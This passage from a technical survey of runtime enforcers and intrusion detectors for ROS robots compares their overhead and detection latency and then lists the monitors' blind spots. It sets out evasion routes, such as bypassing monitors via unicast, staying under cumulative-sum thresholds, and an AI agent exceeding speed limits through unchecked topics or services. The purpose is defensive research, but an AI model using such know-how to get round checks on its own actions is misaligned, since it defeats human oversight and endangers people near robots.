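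The delay depends mainly on how many messages are sent per second. Ferrando and colleagues ran ten nodes that each published on one topic. At a combined 1,000 messages a second, the monitors added less than a millisecond. At 5,000, a single monitor added about 270% overhead, making the system almost four times slower, and messages could arrive seconds late. Using ten monitors, one per topic, reduced the overhead to about 9%. At 10,000 messages a second, even ten monitors could not keep up.

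The bottleneck was the oracle, which receives messages from each monitor one at a time to preserve their order. The test used a rule that every message satisfies and that takes constant time to check, so more complex rules could reach the limit sooner. A topic with 20 velocity commands a second is far below these rates. On a busier topic, the enforcer should also discard messages that have waited too long, since a velocity command that arrives several seconds late may be more dangerous than none.

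### Rules that depend on the order of messages

*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) extended ROSMonitoring to services and to rules about the order of messages on different topics. For a service, the monitor checks the request before calling the server and the response before passing it back. If either breaks a rule, the monitor publishes an error and notifies the client.

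The researchers wrote their rules in a temporal logic with an operator called `once`, which means "at some earlier time". A rule for the delivery robot in the same notation might be:

```
forall[i]. {topic: "/open_lid", job: *i}
  -> once({topic: "/job_approved", job: *i})
```

This rule lets the robot open its lid only after someone has approved the same job. But messages on two topics can reach the monitor in the wrong order. If the approval arrives just after the command to open the lid, the monitor blocks a legitimate delivery. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues tested the tool on a battery monitor for a firefighting drone and saw this kind of error in every run in which messages were not put back in order.

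ROSMonitoring 2.0 can restore the order by holding messages back. It keeps a separate queue for each topic or service and releases the message with the earliest timestamp only when every queue contains at least one. In the drone test, the monitor made no errors with reordering on, but the delays became much longer, whereas they were negligible without it. The battery node sent 25 messages a second, and one of the other queues stayed empty until about the 60th message, so by a rough calculation the earliest messages waited more than two seconds.

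Reordering can also stop a robot completely. Suppose the monitor orders messages across `/open_lid` and `/lid_status`, and the lid node publishes its status only after the lid has moved. The monitor holds the command until a status message arrives, and the lid node waits for the command, so the lid never moves. The researchers avoided such deadlocks by leaving some topics out of the ordering, and plan to add a time limit on waiting.

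Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues recommend reordering for safety-critical systems in which speed matters less, so it would be a poor choice for velocity commands. In 2024, only the ROS 1 version supported reordering, although the ROS 2 version did support services.

### Rejecting a navigation goal

Neither version could follow a complete ROS 2 action, such as the navigation request that the hijacked `recorder` node sent on the TIAGo. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) added support for actions, so an enforcer can reject a goal before the robot starts to move.

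An action consists of three services and two topics, linked by an identifier for each goal. The enforcer has to respect this protocol. If it dropped a goal request, the client would wait for a reply that never came. If it dropped the feedback from a goal already under way, the robot would continue while the client received no progress updates. The right response therefore depends on when the enforcer finds the violation.

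| Message that breaks a rule | Enforcer's response | Likely effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Request to start a goal | Tells the client that the goal was rejected and doesn't call the server | It never starts |
| Server's acceptance of a goal | Cancels the goal and tells the client that it was rejected | It may start briefly |
| Feedback or status | Tries to cancel the goal and withholds the message | It stops if the server accepts the cancellation |
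| Request for the result | Reports an unknown status | It carries on |

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the enforcer on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. One rule let the robot drive only while its arm was in a safe position, and another rejected new arm movements and gripper openings while the robot was driving. The enforcer rejected conflicting goals and forwarded the others, and it required no changes to Nav2 or the arm's software. Nav2 alone could not have applied either rule, because each depends on the state of both the wheels and the arm.

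For the TIAGo, a rule could compare each goal with a list of permitted destinations. Checking the sender would be harder, since the event the monitor sends to the oracle identifies the action and the goal but apparently not the client. The administrator also has to name the clients to redirect, so a rogue client that isn't named could probably call Nav2 directly unless SROS2 permissions prevent it.

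The added time grew roughly in proportion to the number of goals, and longer results and more client-server pairs increased it further. All the checks in one monitor share a single connection to the oracle, so a slow check can delay other goals, and even an operator's request to cancel one. The tests ran goals one after another, so they don't show how long these delays would be on a busy robot.

### ROS-Defender: filtering in the network switch

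In ROS-Defender, Rivera and colleagues moved enforcement out of the robot's programs and into the network. They used software-defined networking, in which a central controller program sets which traffic a switch forwards. ROS-Defender combines a detector called ROSWatch, a network controller called ROSDN and a policy language.

ROSWatch reads network traffic and the nodes' logs. Besides its list of permitted nodes and its rule for shutdowns, it has thresholds for traffic volume, publishing rate, rate of dropped messages, message age and the time between messages. Each rule has a priority based on the potential damage. After an alarm, ROSWatch can change the firewall rules, for example to block all packets from a compromised node.

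To enforce the rules, ROSDN queries the ROS 1 master for a list of nodes and topics and scans for open ports to check that the list is accurate. It then matches each port to its node, topic or service and gives the switch the corresponding forwarding rules. Each connection between a publisher and a subscriber needs about two forwarding rules, and each node needs one more for its connection to the master.

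The policy language lets an administrator write rules using the names of nodes and topics instead of port numbers. A rule specifies a source, a destination and an action: allow, drop, log or copy. It can also limit bandwidth, for instance by allowing the first 100 Mb/s from a node and dropping the rest, which would contain a flood. Another option estimates whether traffic is encrypted by measuring how random its bytes look. Administrators can add their own actions in Python.

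Rivera and colleagues tested ROSDN on a real TurtleBot3, with a wireless switch and a laptop that ran both ROSDN and the ROS master. Sensor data took 24 ms to reach the robot's software, up from 16.4 ms without ROSDN. The run, including start-up, took 49.5 seconds with ROSDN, up from 46.7 seconds without it. It took 55.1 seconds with only SROS, the early security extension for ROS 1, and 68.7 seconds with both systems.

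The effect on robots that had already started was smaller, according to simulations of five kinds of robot.

| Simulated robot | Task time without ROSDN | Task time with ROSDN | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 170.5 s | 173.3 s | 1.6% |
| Husky ground vehicle | 33.6 s | 34.6 s | 3.0% |
| AR Drone | 23.7 s | 25.5 s | 7.7% |
| ABB industrial arm | 17.6 s | 19.1 s | 8.6% |
| TurtleBot | 42.1 s | 46.5 s | 10.5% |

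The researchers attribute the small increases to the robots' motors, which probably limited the speed of the tasks more than the network did.

Changes to the system take much longer to process than individual messages. ROSDN's first scan of the TurtleBot took 33 seconds, and ROSDN can't filter new connections correctly until the scan finishes, so a cautious administrator would keep the robot stationary until then. When a node used an unknown port, ROSDN took 1.28 seconds to check it and another 15.2 seconds to update its model fully. Adding a forwarding rule without such an update took 5 milliseconds.

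The paper reports this overhead but not a detection rate or a false positive rate, so there is no evidence of how many attacks ROSWatch would catch or how often it would block a genuine node by mistake.

A switch also can't filter messages between nodes on the same computer. If the camera node and the wheel controller both run on the delivery robot's main computer, a hijacked camera node can send velocity commands that never reach the switch. In ROS 2, several topics can share a port, so moving the design to ROS 2 would require reading the ROS data in each packet, as ROS-FM does.

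### AVGuardian: removing excess publishing rights

SROS2 permissions apply to whole topics, but a node may need to change only one field of the messages it publishes. In *AVGuardian*, Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues (2020) looked for such excess rights in Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that originally ran on ROS 1. Their tool traced how each program used every message field and found 581 cases. In 520 of them, a program received a field it never used, and in the other 61, a program could change a field it only needed to copy from another message.

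Both kinds can be dangerous. One node in Apollo's satellite positioning driver copies the car's position into a message that the software uses to locate obstacles. In simulation, the researchers took control of this node and altered the copied values, which made a vehicle ahead appear to be in another lane, and the car drove into it. In another attack, they set the height of a laser scan to zero, which removed all obstacles from the scan. Excess reading rights exposed the vehicle identification number to a driver that didn't need it.

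AVGuardian modifies the ROS library that every node uses to send and receive messages. Before a publisher sends a message, the library blanks the fields that the subscriber doesn't need. To protect a copied field, the original publisher signs it, and the final subscriber verifies the signature. If the signature doesn't match, the subscriber raises an alarm and fetches the value directly from the original publisher. Each signature includes a timestamp so an attacker can't reuse old values.

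The node before the compromised one removes the unneeded fields and the node after it verifies the signatures, so the attacker can't switch either check off. This works only if the attacker controls a single node, as Hong and colleagues assume. AVGuardian also protects only the fields that a node shouldn't change. If an attacker hijacks the program that computes the steering command, AVGuardian can't identify a false steering angle, because the program is supposed to change that field.

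In tests with recorded driving data, the average time from a position estimate to the resulting control command rose from 110 to 118 ms, with a worst case of 138 ms. Creating signatures caused 72% of the added time, at about 1.75 ms per field.

Zhang, Singapuram and colleagues (2022), who included several of the same researchers, instead proposed a centralised enforcer in *AVMaestro*. They argue that earlier defences usually have a narrow purpose and work on only one platform.

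### Picaros: controlling where data may go next

Access control determines who may read a message but not what the reader does with it. A node with permission to read the camera feed can republish the images on another topic. *Decentralized Information-Flow Control for ROS2* (Pandya, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a system called Picaros.

In Picaros, the camera node attaches a tag to each image. A message's label $L_m$ is the set of its tags, and a node may read the message only if its own label $L_n$ contains all of them:

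$$L_m \subseteq L_n.$$

Anything the node then publishes carries the same tags. For example, if an object detector reads tagged images, its output is tagged too, and a logging program needs the camera node's permission to read that output. The camera node can authorise a trusted program to remove the tag, such as after blurring faces.

Picaros encrypts each message instead of blocking its delivery, and only a node with the keys for all the message's tags can decrypt it. The keys stay in protected memory that the node's own code can't read, so the node can't hand them to an accomplice. This avoids the single point of failure of a central enforcer that handles each message, but every node that handles a tagged message has to decrypt it and encrypt its own output.

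This makes Picaros slow. In standard iRobot test applications, messages that took about 1 ms to cross the system with SROS2 took between 10 and 317 ms with Picaros. The longest delay was in a 20-node application in which seven nodes added tags. Memory use rose by 13–62% and power consumption by 5–11%.

Velocity commands sent at 20 Hz are 50 ms apart, so a delay of 317 ms makes Picaros better suited to camera recordings than to control loops. Its labels protect only secrecy, so they would not prevent a hijacked node from publishing a false velocity command.

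### How much delay the robot can tolerate

The delays in the table are not directly comparable, because some figures cover one message and others a whole chain of programs.

| Enforcer | What the researchers timed | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSRV | Messages on a LandShark | Not reported | A few ms more |
| ROSMonitoring, 1,000 messages a second | Messages between ten test nodes | Not reported | Less than 1 ms more |
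| ROS-Defender | Sensor data on a TurtleBot3 | 16.4 ms | 24 ms |
| AVGuardian | Position estimate to control command | 110 ms | 118 ms |
| Picaros | One message through an iRobot application | 0.9 to 1.3 ms | 10 to 317 ms |

A robot moving at 1 m/s travels less than a centimetre in the 7.6 ms that ROS-Defender added, and about 32 cm during Picaros's longest delay. But an average may hide the longest delays, which matter most. An enforcer that normally takes 1 ms but occasionally takes 600 ms would trigger the wheel controller's timeout, so an administrator should measure the slowest messages when the robot is busiest.

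### Enforcers for robots that language models control

*ROSClaw* (2026) connects an AI agent to a ROS 2 robot and checks every command the agent issues, enforcing speed limits and a list of permitted topics, services and actions. When it blocks a command, it logs the attempt and sends the agent the reason so the agent can plan again. A separate emergency stop works regardless of what the agent does.

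Without the list, an agent could exceed the speed limit by publishing on a different command topic, calling an unchecked service or changing one of the robot's settings. An attacker on the delivery robot could use the same methods. For example, an enforcer on `smoothed_cmd_vel` would not detect a service call that changes the wheel controller's settings.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses physically safe but unauthorised commands, such as a smooth drive to a restricted zone. An authorised person or system signs each mission. One gate checks that the model's proposed action belongs to that mission, and another checks that the action is safe. The robot's controller receives only actions that pass both. The design gives no guarantee if an attacker compromises the authorisation gate, and it relies on a trusted clock, key store and estimate of the robot's state.

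ROSClaw's check covers only the agent's commands. A rogue node that publishes directly on the wheel controller's topic bypasses the check, so the robot would still need permissions or another enforcer on that topic.

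## Measuring how many attacks are caught and how quickly

A detector is useful to a moving robot only if it catches most attacks early, but researchers rarely measure detection delay. In *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors*, Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2025) found that only three of the 17 conference papers they reviewed on detecting attacks and errors reported any measure of time. For ROS 2, the most suitable public dataset is probably ROSPaCe, which Boone and Afghah used to test their transfer method. Its makers designed it for measuring both detection delay and the number of attacks caught.

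### How ROSPaCe alternates normal operation and attacks

Puccetti and colleagues recorded ROSPaCe on a prototype that monitors passengers in a tram carriage. A camera sends video to a server running ROS 2, and the attacker's laptop is connected to the same switch. Software on the server captured every packet. It also took 30 readings five times a second: 25 from the operating system, such as free memory, and five from ROS 2, such as the number of publishers on a topic. Each data point combines one packet with the readings taken within 100 ms of it.

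A script on the laptop repeated the same cycle:

1. The system runs normally for 30 seconds.
2. The laptop attacks for up to 60 seconds.
3. The attack stops and the system has 10 seconds to recover. The researchers discarded the data from this period.
4. The cycle starts again with the same attack. The plan was 400 repeats before moving on to the next attack.

The dataset has 30.2 million data points, 78% of them from attacks. The table combines the average lengths from the dataset paper with the number of attack episodes that Puccetti and Ceccarelli counted.

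| Attack | What it does | Episodes | Average duration | Average data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN flood | Opens many TCP connections and leaves them half finished | 294 | 61 s | 43,303 |
| IPv6 flood | Overloads the network | 20 | 30 s | 398,655 |
| Nmap scan | Identifies the server's operating system | 362 | 22 s | 1,377 |
| ROS 2 reconnaissance | Sends a forged DDS packet to obtain a list of nodes | 214 | 13 s | 1,907 |
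| ROS 2 node crash | Sends a DDS message with a false length | 101 | 1 s | 51 |
| ROS 2 reflection | Redirects a node to a malicious server that floods it | 182 | 4 s | 24 |

ROSPaCe can be used to measure detection delay because each attack episode has a known start and follows a period without attacks. It gives 1,173 measurements of delay, while the published GVR-BOT recording gives only one because it switches from normal to attack once.

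The measured delay starts when the laptop launches the attack, so it includes any time the attack needs to affect the server. Ordinary camera packets sent during an attack count as attack data, so even a very good detector might not flag every attack data point.

Because the cycle is regular, a model given timestamps could learn that an attack starts every time 30 seconds have passed. Puccetti and colleagues therefore released a second version, in which they cut a random part from both ends of each episode and restarted the clock at zero. A model could still use the time to detect some attacks, because the normal part never lasts longer than about 30 seconds and any later data point must come from an attack. Removing the timestamps from the model's input is safer.

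The dataset's coverage is also limited, because the tram monitor has no motors and none of the six attacks injects commands or falsifies sensor data.

### Why latency needs a second measure

A missed attack has no attack latency, so the sequence detection rate has to account for misses. An episode counts as caught after one correct detection, because a single alarm can start the response. Average latency normally covers only the caught episodes, so a detector that catches more attacks can look slower. Suppose a detector with a strict threshold catches five of ten attacks, each after 1 second, for an average latency of 1 second. With a looser threshold, it also catches the other five, each after 20 seconds, and the average rises to 10.5 seconds even though no attack takes longer to detect than before.

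Puccetti and Ceccarelli avoid this in their graphs by counting a missed attack's full duration as its latency. In the example, the average then falls from 15.5 to 10.5 seconds.

### Two tests of the same classifier

In one of two tests of XGBoost, a gradient-boosting method, Puccetti and colleagues removed the timestamps, shuffled all the data points, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. XGBoost classified 99.6% of the test points correctly.

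The episode test kept each normal period together with the attack that followed it, and randomly assigned 60% of these pairs to training and 40% to testing. With false positives limited to one in 10,000 normal data points, XGBoost caught 243 of the 471 attacks, or 52%.

| Attack | Episodes caught | Sequence detection rate | Average latency when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYN flood | 65 of 105 | 62% | 13.08 s |
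| IPv6 flood | 8 of 8 | 100% | 0.18 s |
| Nmap scan | 160 of 162 | 99% | 6.74 s |
| ROS 2 reconnaissance | 5 of 78 | 6% | 5.63 s |
| ROS 2 node crash | 3 of 40 | 8% | 0.05 s |
| ROS 2 reflection | 2 of 78 | 3% | 20.10 s |

The paper gives the rate for reconnaissance as 0.12, but 5 of 78 is 0.06. XGBoost caught 85% of the three general network attacks but only 5% of the three specific to ROS 2.

The average latencies for the ROS 2 attacks mean little because they leave out nearly all the episodes. The average of 0.05 seconds for node crashes comes from three detected episodes and excludes 37 missed ones. The average for reflection comes from two detections, one after 0.03 seconds and the other after 40.17 seconds.

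The gap between the two tests has no single cause. The shuffled test allowed far more false positives and pooled all six attacks. It also put data points from the same episode into both training and testing, a form of data leakage. The operating-system readings make the leakage worse. During an IPv6 flood, the server received about 13,000 packets a second but took only five readings, so thousands of data points share the same values, and shuffling puts some of them in training and others in the test.

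Removing the timestamps may not have been enough either. Four of the five operating-system measurements that were most informative about the labels are running totals since the computer started, such as the number of memory pages freed. These totals only go up, so they work much like a clock. If the researchers left them in, XGBoost could have learned which ranges of values belonged to attacks.

The episode test is a much better guide to how the detector would perform in use, but it has a similar weakness because it kept the time-related features and all the episodes came from the same system and four days.

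### Correcting the false positive rate

For the shuffled test, Puccetti and colleagues report false positive rates of 5.7% for an isolation forest and 0.18% for XGBoost. They calculated them with the formula

$$\frac{FP}{TP + FP},$$

which is one minus the precision. It gives the share of alarms that are false. The standard false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is more than three times as high here.

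The calculation below, which is not in the paper, recovers the standard rate from the published scores. It assumes that the test set had the same class shares as the whole dataset, so 10,000 test points would include 7,800 from attacks and 2,200 normal ones. $q$ is the rate as printed.

| Step | Isolation forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Published recall | 0.895 | 0.997 |
| Printed rate $q$ | 0.057 | 0.0018 |
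| True positives: 7,800 × recall | 6,981 | 7,777 |
| False positives: $TP \times q/(1-q)$ | 422 | 14 |
| Standard rate: false positives / 2,200 | **About 19%** | **About 0.6%** |

The published accuracy of 87.5% supports the correction. Under the correction, the isolation forest would miss 819 attack points and wrongly flag 422 normal ones, which gives an accuracy of 87.6%. If it had flagged only 5.7% of the normal points, its accuracy would have been about 90.6%.

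By the corrected figures, the isolation forest flags almost one normal packet in five, rather than one in 17. The original rate was already poor, and the corrected rate makes the detector unusable without a great deal of further filtering.

It is less clear whether the error affects the episode test. Puccetti and colleagues correctly describe the test's limit as one false positive per 10,000 normal data points. If their software used the printed formula, the actual limit could have been up to 3.5 times as high, because the dataset has 3.5 attack points for every normal one. Puccetti and Ceccarelli print the standard formula in their 2025 paper, but most of the results are unchanged.

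Even the intended limit of one false positive in 10,000 data points is loose for continuous use. The normal periods average about 190 data points a second, so this limit would allow roughly one false positive a minute.

### Five detectors on the same attacks

*Detection Latencies of Anomaly Detectors* (Puccetti and Ceccarelli, 2024) compared five detectors on ROSPaCe. XGBoost, extremely randomised trees and an isolation forest classify each data point separately. The other two are long short-term memory (LSTM) neural networks, which read ten consecutive data points at a time. The larger one, LSTMCD, has additional layers. The study assigned whole episodes to training (60%), validation (10%) or testing (30%), and limited the false positive rate to 0.01.

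None of the five correctly flagged any data point from a node crash or a reflection attack. The table shows each attack's sequence detection rate and average latency from the longer 2025 version of the study.

| Attack | XGBoost | Randomised trees | Isolation forest | LSTMCD | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN flood | 69%, 12.9 s | 36%, 8.7 s | 74%, 2.6 s | 78%, 6.0 s | 28%, 39.4 s |
| IPv6 flood | 100%, 0.1 s | 67%, 7.2 s | 11%, 1.8 s | 100%, 9.5 s | 97%, 11.6 s |
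| Nmap scan | 100%, 10.1 s | 100%, 10.0 s | 0% | 100%, 1.2 s | 0% |
| ROS 2 reconnaissance | 13%, 4.3 s | 1%, 7.2 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROS 2 node crash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ROS 2 reflection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 50%, 6.8 s | 39%, 8.3 s | 18%, 2.2 s | 49%, 5.6 s | 34% (doubtful), 25.5 s |

XGBoost and LSTMCD caught almost the same share of attacks, but their detection delays were very different. Puccetti and Ceccarelli calculated how much an attacker could do during those delays. The Nmap scan checks about 30 network ports a second, so it could check about 300 before XGBoost detected it and 37 before LSTMCD did. But XGBoost detected the IPv6 flood about 100 times faster than LSTMCD.

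In the last row, the isolation forest has the shortest average latency although it caught only 18% of the attacks, because its average leaves out the ones it missed. The overall latencies are simple averages of the figures for each type of attack, so the rare IPv6 flood counts as much as the common SYN flood. The LSTM's 34% seems to cover only the two floods. Weighted by the number of episodes in the dataset, its detection rate across all attacks is about 9%.

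The ROS 2 attacks were hard to detect partly because they produced little data. A node crash lasts about a second, and the monitoring software sometimes crashed too. To save computation, the 2024 study also kept only about one data point in three, which left an average of 19 points for a node crash and seven for a reflection attack.

A simpler detector, such as a timing test or a graph rule, might do better on node crashes because it should reveal the missing node. ROSPaCe is poorly suited to testing this because its data stops when the attack does. If the node's lease expires during the ten-second recovery period, which the researchers discarded, the dataset won't contain the evidence.

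### Why long floods dominate pooled scores

A pooled score treats every data point equally, whichever attack it belongs to. If attack $k$ has $n_k$ data points and the detector's recall on it is $R_k$, the pooled recall is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k n_k R_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

The table shows the weights that follow from Puccetti and Ceccarelli's counts.

| Attack | Share of episodes | Share of attack data points |
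|---|---|---|
| SYN flood and IPv6 flood | 27% | 96% |
| Nmap scan | 31% | 2% |
| ROS 2 reconnaissance | 18% | 2% |
| ROS 2 node crash and reflection | 24% | 0.04% |

A detector that flagged every flood packet and nothing else would have a pooled recall of 96% and an F1 score of 0.98, but it would miss 73% of the attacks. Pooled results such as Boone and Afghah's 87.9% accuracy on ROSPaCe are therefore almost no help in judging how well a detector catches node crashes or reflection attacks.

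The formula also shows two errors in the published scores. LSTMCD's pooled recall of 0.911 can't be right, because pooled recall is an average of the recalls on each attack, and none of those is above 0.872. XGBoost's pooled recall of 0.991 is probably a misprint, since a value of about 0.91 would fit the accuracy and F1 score printed beside it.

Pooled recall can also make a detector look too weak. On a second dataset, from an industrial sensor network, XGBoost flagged only 24% of the data points in one kind of flood but caught every episode, after about one second on average. That is a good result for starting a response.

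### Catches that could be luck

The sequence detection rate has a weakness of its own. It counts an attack as caught if the detector flags one data point, and a long attack offers thousands of chances. Suppose that a useless detector flags data points at random with probability $q$. It catches an attack of $n$ data points with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

The table compares this with XGBoost's results at both limits, which neither paper does. The comparison uses the average length of each attack, reduced to about a third for the 1% limit to match the smaller sample.

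| Attack | Random flags, 0.01% | XGBoost, 0.01% | Random flags, 1% | XGBoost, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN flood | 99% | 62% | 100% | 69% |
| IPv6 flood | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nmap scan | 13% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| ROS 2 reconnaissance | 17% | 6% | Almost 100% | 13% |
| ROS 2 node crash | 0.5% | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| ROS 2 reflection | 0.2% | 3% | 7% | 0% |

At the 1% limit, XGBoost never does clearly better than random flags, so a high sequence detection rate at a loose limit is weak evidence that a detector works. XGBoost may still be useful, because real false positives tend to cluster and so hit fewer separate episodes than random flags would, and because it may have stayed well below the limit.

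Recall on each attack helps show whether a model detected the attack or flagged it by chance. At the 1% limit, XGBoost flagged 99.9% of the data points in IPv6 floods, 89% in SYN floods and 36% in Nmap scans, all far above the 1% expected from random flagging. It flagged only 0.7% in reconnaissance, so its detections in 13% of those episodes could easily be false positives that happened to fall within an attack.

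The same reasoning applies to the LSTM, which flagged only 3% of the data points in IPv6 floods but caught 97% of the episodes. Puccetti and Ceccarelli suggest that one particular packet or operation may always reveal the attack. Each episode has more than 100,000 data points, so a few scattered flags would also give this result.

The stricter limit is more informative. Under it, XGBoost catches 99% of Nmap scans, compared with the 13% expected from random flags. It also catches three of the 40 node crashes. This is unlikely to be luck, since random flags would catch about 0.2 on average, but a detector that misses 37 of 40 crashes is still of little use.

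### Trading false alarms against delay

Lowering a detector's threshold can't delay its first detection of an attack, because it still flags every data point it flagged before. However, it also flags more false positives. Puccetti and Ceccarelli therefore plot latency against the false positive rate, and in their tests the limit set on that rate sometimes changed which detector was better.

They also tried to improve the detectors by adding the mean, variance and trend of some measurements over fixed time windows. With ten-second windows, XGBoost caught 54% of the ROSPaCe attacks instead of 50%. With five-second windows, the randomised trees caught 53% instead of 39%, mainly because they caught many more SYN floods. At a limit of 0.05%, however, the randomised trees caught more than XGBoost, 38% against 36%. Neither method caught a node crash or a reflection attack with any of the windows.

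The latencies from this experiment are probably too short. The researchers calculated the statistics for each window and attached them to every data point in it, so a data point at the start of a ten-second window carries information from the following ten seconds. A live detector would have to wait for the window to end, or use only past data.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several positive results in a row. *Leakage-Aware Retrofit Monitoring for Collaborative Robot Anomaly Detection* tested this with a motion sensor attached to a collaborative robot arm. The test used 384 normal and 384 anomalous windows from two later events that the researchers had kept out of training.

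| Positive results required | False positives | Missed windows | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 in a row | 2 | 8 | 97.9% |
| 11 in a row | 0 | 20 | 94.8% |

Requiring five results in a row made an unusable detector produce very few false alarms and reduced recall by only 2%, but recall doesn't measure the delay. Eleven results took 100 seconds to collect, which implies about 40 seconds for five. That may be acceptable for a slowly developing fault, but a delivery robot driving at 1 m/s would travel 40 metres in that time. The test also reset the count at the known boundaries between events, which a live detector could not do.

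### A procedure for testing a detector

Puccetti and Ceccarelli recommend organising the data into episodes, calculating the usual scores, measuring latency and detection rate at several false positive rates, and then choosing a limit. The procedure below follows these steps but fixes the limit before the test, so that nobody can choose the limit that gives the best results.

1. **Record many separate attacks.** Start each one after a normal period of random length, and keep recording afterwards so that late detections count. A small number of episodes proves little. XGBoost caught all eight IPv6 floods, but a detector that catches only 69% of such floods would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. It takes 29 catches without a miss to rule out a true rate below 90% with the same confidence.

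2. **Split the data by episode.** Keep each attack and the normal period before it together, and if possible put whole days in either training or testing. Puccetti (2024), in *attack_error_latencies*, published code that shuffles the episodes without changing the order of the data inside them. Remove timestamps and running totals from the model's input.

3. **Fix the false positive rate.** Choose the highest acceptable value of FP / (FP + TN), and set the threshold on normal data that is in neither the training set nor the test set. To confirm a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the detector has to process about 30,000 independent normal observations without a false positive. With one-second windows, that takes more than eight hours of normal driving.

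4. **Run the test once with that threshold.** Report the false positive rate that the detector actually had on the test data, since it may differ from the chosen limit.

5. **Report each attack separately.** Give the number of episodes caught and the total, not just a percentage, and compare it with the number that random flags would catch at the same false positive rate.

6. **Report the latency beside the number caught.** Give the median and the slowest detection, and list the misses separately. If the detector uses windows or waits for several positive results, measure the time until it could really have raised the alarm.

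The table shows example results for the delivery robot, using invented numbers. The detector makes one decision a second, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and each attack lasts 20 seconds. Flags raised at random at that rate would catch about one attack in 50.

| Attack | Caught | Expected from random flags | Median latency | Slowest detection | Distance at 1 m/s before the slowest detection |
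|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false commands a second | 50 of 50 | 1 | 0.6 s | 1.0 s | 1 m |
| 2 false commands a second | 31 of 50 | 1 | 7 s | 18 s | 18 m |
| False odometry | 2 of 50 | 1 | Too few to say | 15 s | 15 m |

This detector would be a reasonable defence against fast command injection. It catches slow injection too late to protect anyone near the robot, and it caught false odometry twice, which is close to what chance would produce. A single score pooled across these attacks would not show the differences.

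## Finding what the detector cannot see

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that didn't adapt to the detector. An attacker who knows about the monitor might send messages by a route it doesn't cover, keep a hijacked node's behaviour within normal limits, tamper with the recordings that a detector learns from, or disable the monitor.

A coverage test can find the routes that the monitor misses. The administrator sends a harmless, recognisable message by every route that a command or sensor reading can take, then checks which messages the monitor recorded. On the delivery robot, the routes include every topic, service and action, communication between nodes in the same process, and communication from each computer on the network.

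### Messages that never reach the monitor

Under unicast, each subscriber gets its own copy of a message, so a hijacked publisher could send a false command to the wheel controller without sending a copy to the monitor. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues assume this case does not arise, because RIPS requires an Ethernet network with multicast delivery. They write that running RIPS without multicast and strict SROS2 settings serves no purpose.

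The multicast requirement is a setting in each node's DDS profile, so an attacker who controls a node's process may be able to bypass it by changing how the process sends messages. A defender can check for this by comparing the commands received by the monitor and the wheel controller, for example with probes in the ROS libraries. If the wheel controller regularly reads 25 commands a second and the monitor receives 20, some commands are bypassing the monitor or getting lost on the way. Equal counts don't prove that the contents match, so the comparison should include the speeds in the commands.

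**Ignored topics** are another gap. Administrators exclude topics to limit the load. If they give RIPS a list of topics to read, it ignores the content of all others, including topics that appear later. Its description of the node graph still includes the publishers and subscribers of ignored topics, so graph rules can cover those topics without an extra subscription. Another rule can raise an alarm at any unknown topic name.

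For a large camera stream, the monitor could also subscribe for five seconds at a random time in each five-minute period. This would catch a change that lasts ten minutes, but a ten-second attack would have only about a 5% chance of overlapping a sample.

**Service calls** are invisible to a monitor that reads only topics. RIPS records which services each node offers but not which nodes call them, so it would miss a call that raises a speed limit. The result may still be visible, because ROS 2 nodes normally publish changes to their settings on the topic `/parameter_events`. This topic carries little traffic, so there is rarely a reason to ignore it.

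Actions are partly visible to a topic monitor. An action's two topics carry feedback and the status of active goals, while its three services carry the goal itself, any cancellation and the result. The monitor could therefore detect a navigation goal that nobody assigned, but not the requested destination.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando closed this gap in ROSMonitoring by intercepting all five parts. With one client and one server, interception added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per goal for the action lengths they highlight, which is negligible for a drive across a warehouse. The delay was much more noticeable with many short actions, where a run of 400 goals took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, even though the checking program approved everything without evaluating a rule.

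Nodes that share a process can exchange messages in memory, where packet capture can't record them. A subscribing monitor can still receive a copy, but malicious code in the process can change another node's variables without sending a message. The best protection is to run the wheel controller in its own process and enclave, separate from the nodes that handle camera images or outside requests.

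**Interception below ROS** leaves the node graph unchanged. Ryu and colleagues redirected traffic between ROS 2 nodes through an attacker's computer on the same network, without any keys. The attacker could read and alter every packet when SROS2 was off. Turning SROS2 on stopped the attacker from altering the content, but not from blocking messages or studying their timing.

The interception leaves evidence in the tables that link network addresses to hardware addresses. An administrator can make these entries static for the robot's own computers, and a separate network monitor can raise an alarm if one changes. The robot's monitor should also flag unexpected silence, since an attacker might block only the monitor's copy of the traffic.

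### A hijacked node that behaves normally

A hijacked Nav2 controller that keeps its name, permissions and usual rate gets past graph rules and timing tests. It probably gets past a packet classifier too, because a velocity command has the same fields whatever speeds it contains.

The remaining evidence is in the content of the commands, the robot's motion and the computer that runs the node. Shen et al. and Dash et al. both loaded a malicious library into a trusted program without changing the program's files. Checking those files would miss the attack, but checking which libraries each process has loaded might reveal it before it affected the robot. The library check needs higher privileges than the attacker has, or the attacker could falsify its result.

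### How much error the cumulative sum permits

An attacker can also falsify a sensor by so little that the residual never triggers an alarm. With the cumulative-sum rule, the allowance $b$ and the threshold $\tau$ determine the largest error possible without an alarm.

While $|r| \le b$, the total $S$ can't rise, so the attack can continue indefinitely. Larger residuals are possible for a short time. Each reading adds $|r|-b$, and resetting a negative total to zero can only increase it, so after $n$ readings

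$$S(n) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n}|r_i| - nb.$$

The detector stays silent only while $S(n) \le \tau$, so an undetected attack must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}|r_i| \le \tau + nb.$$

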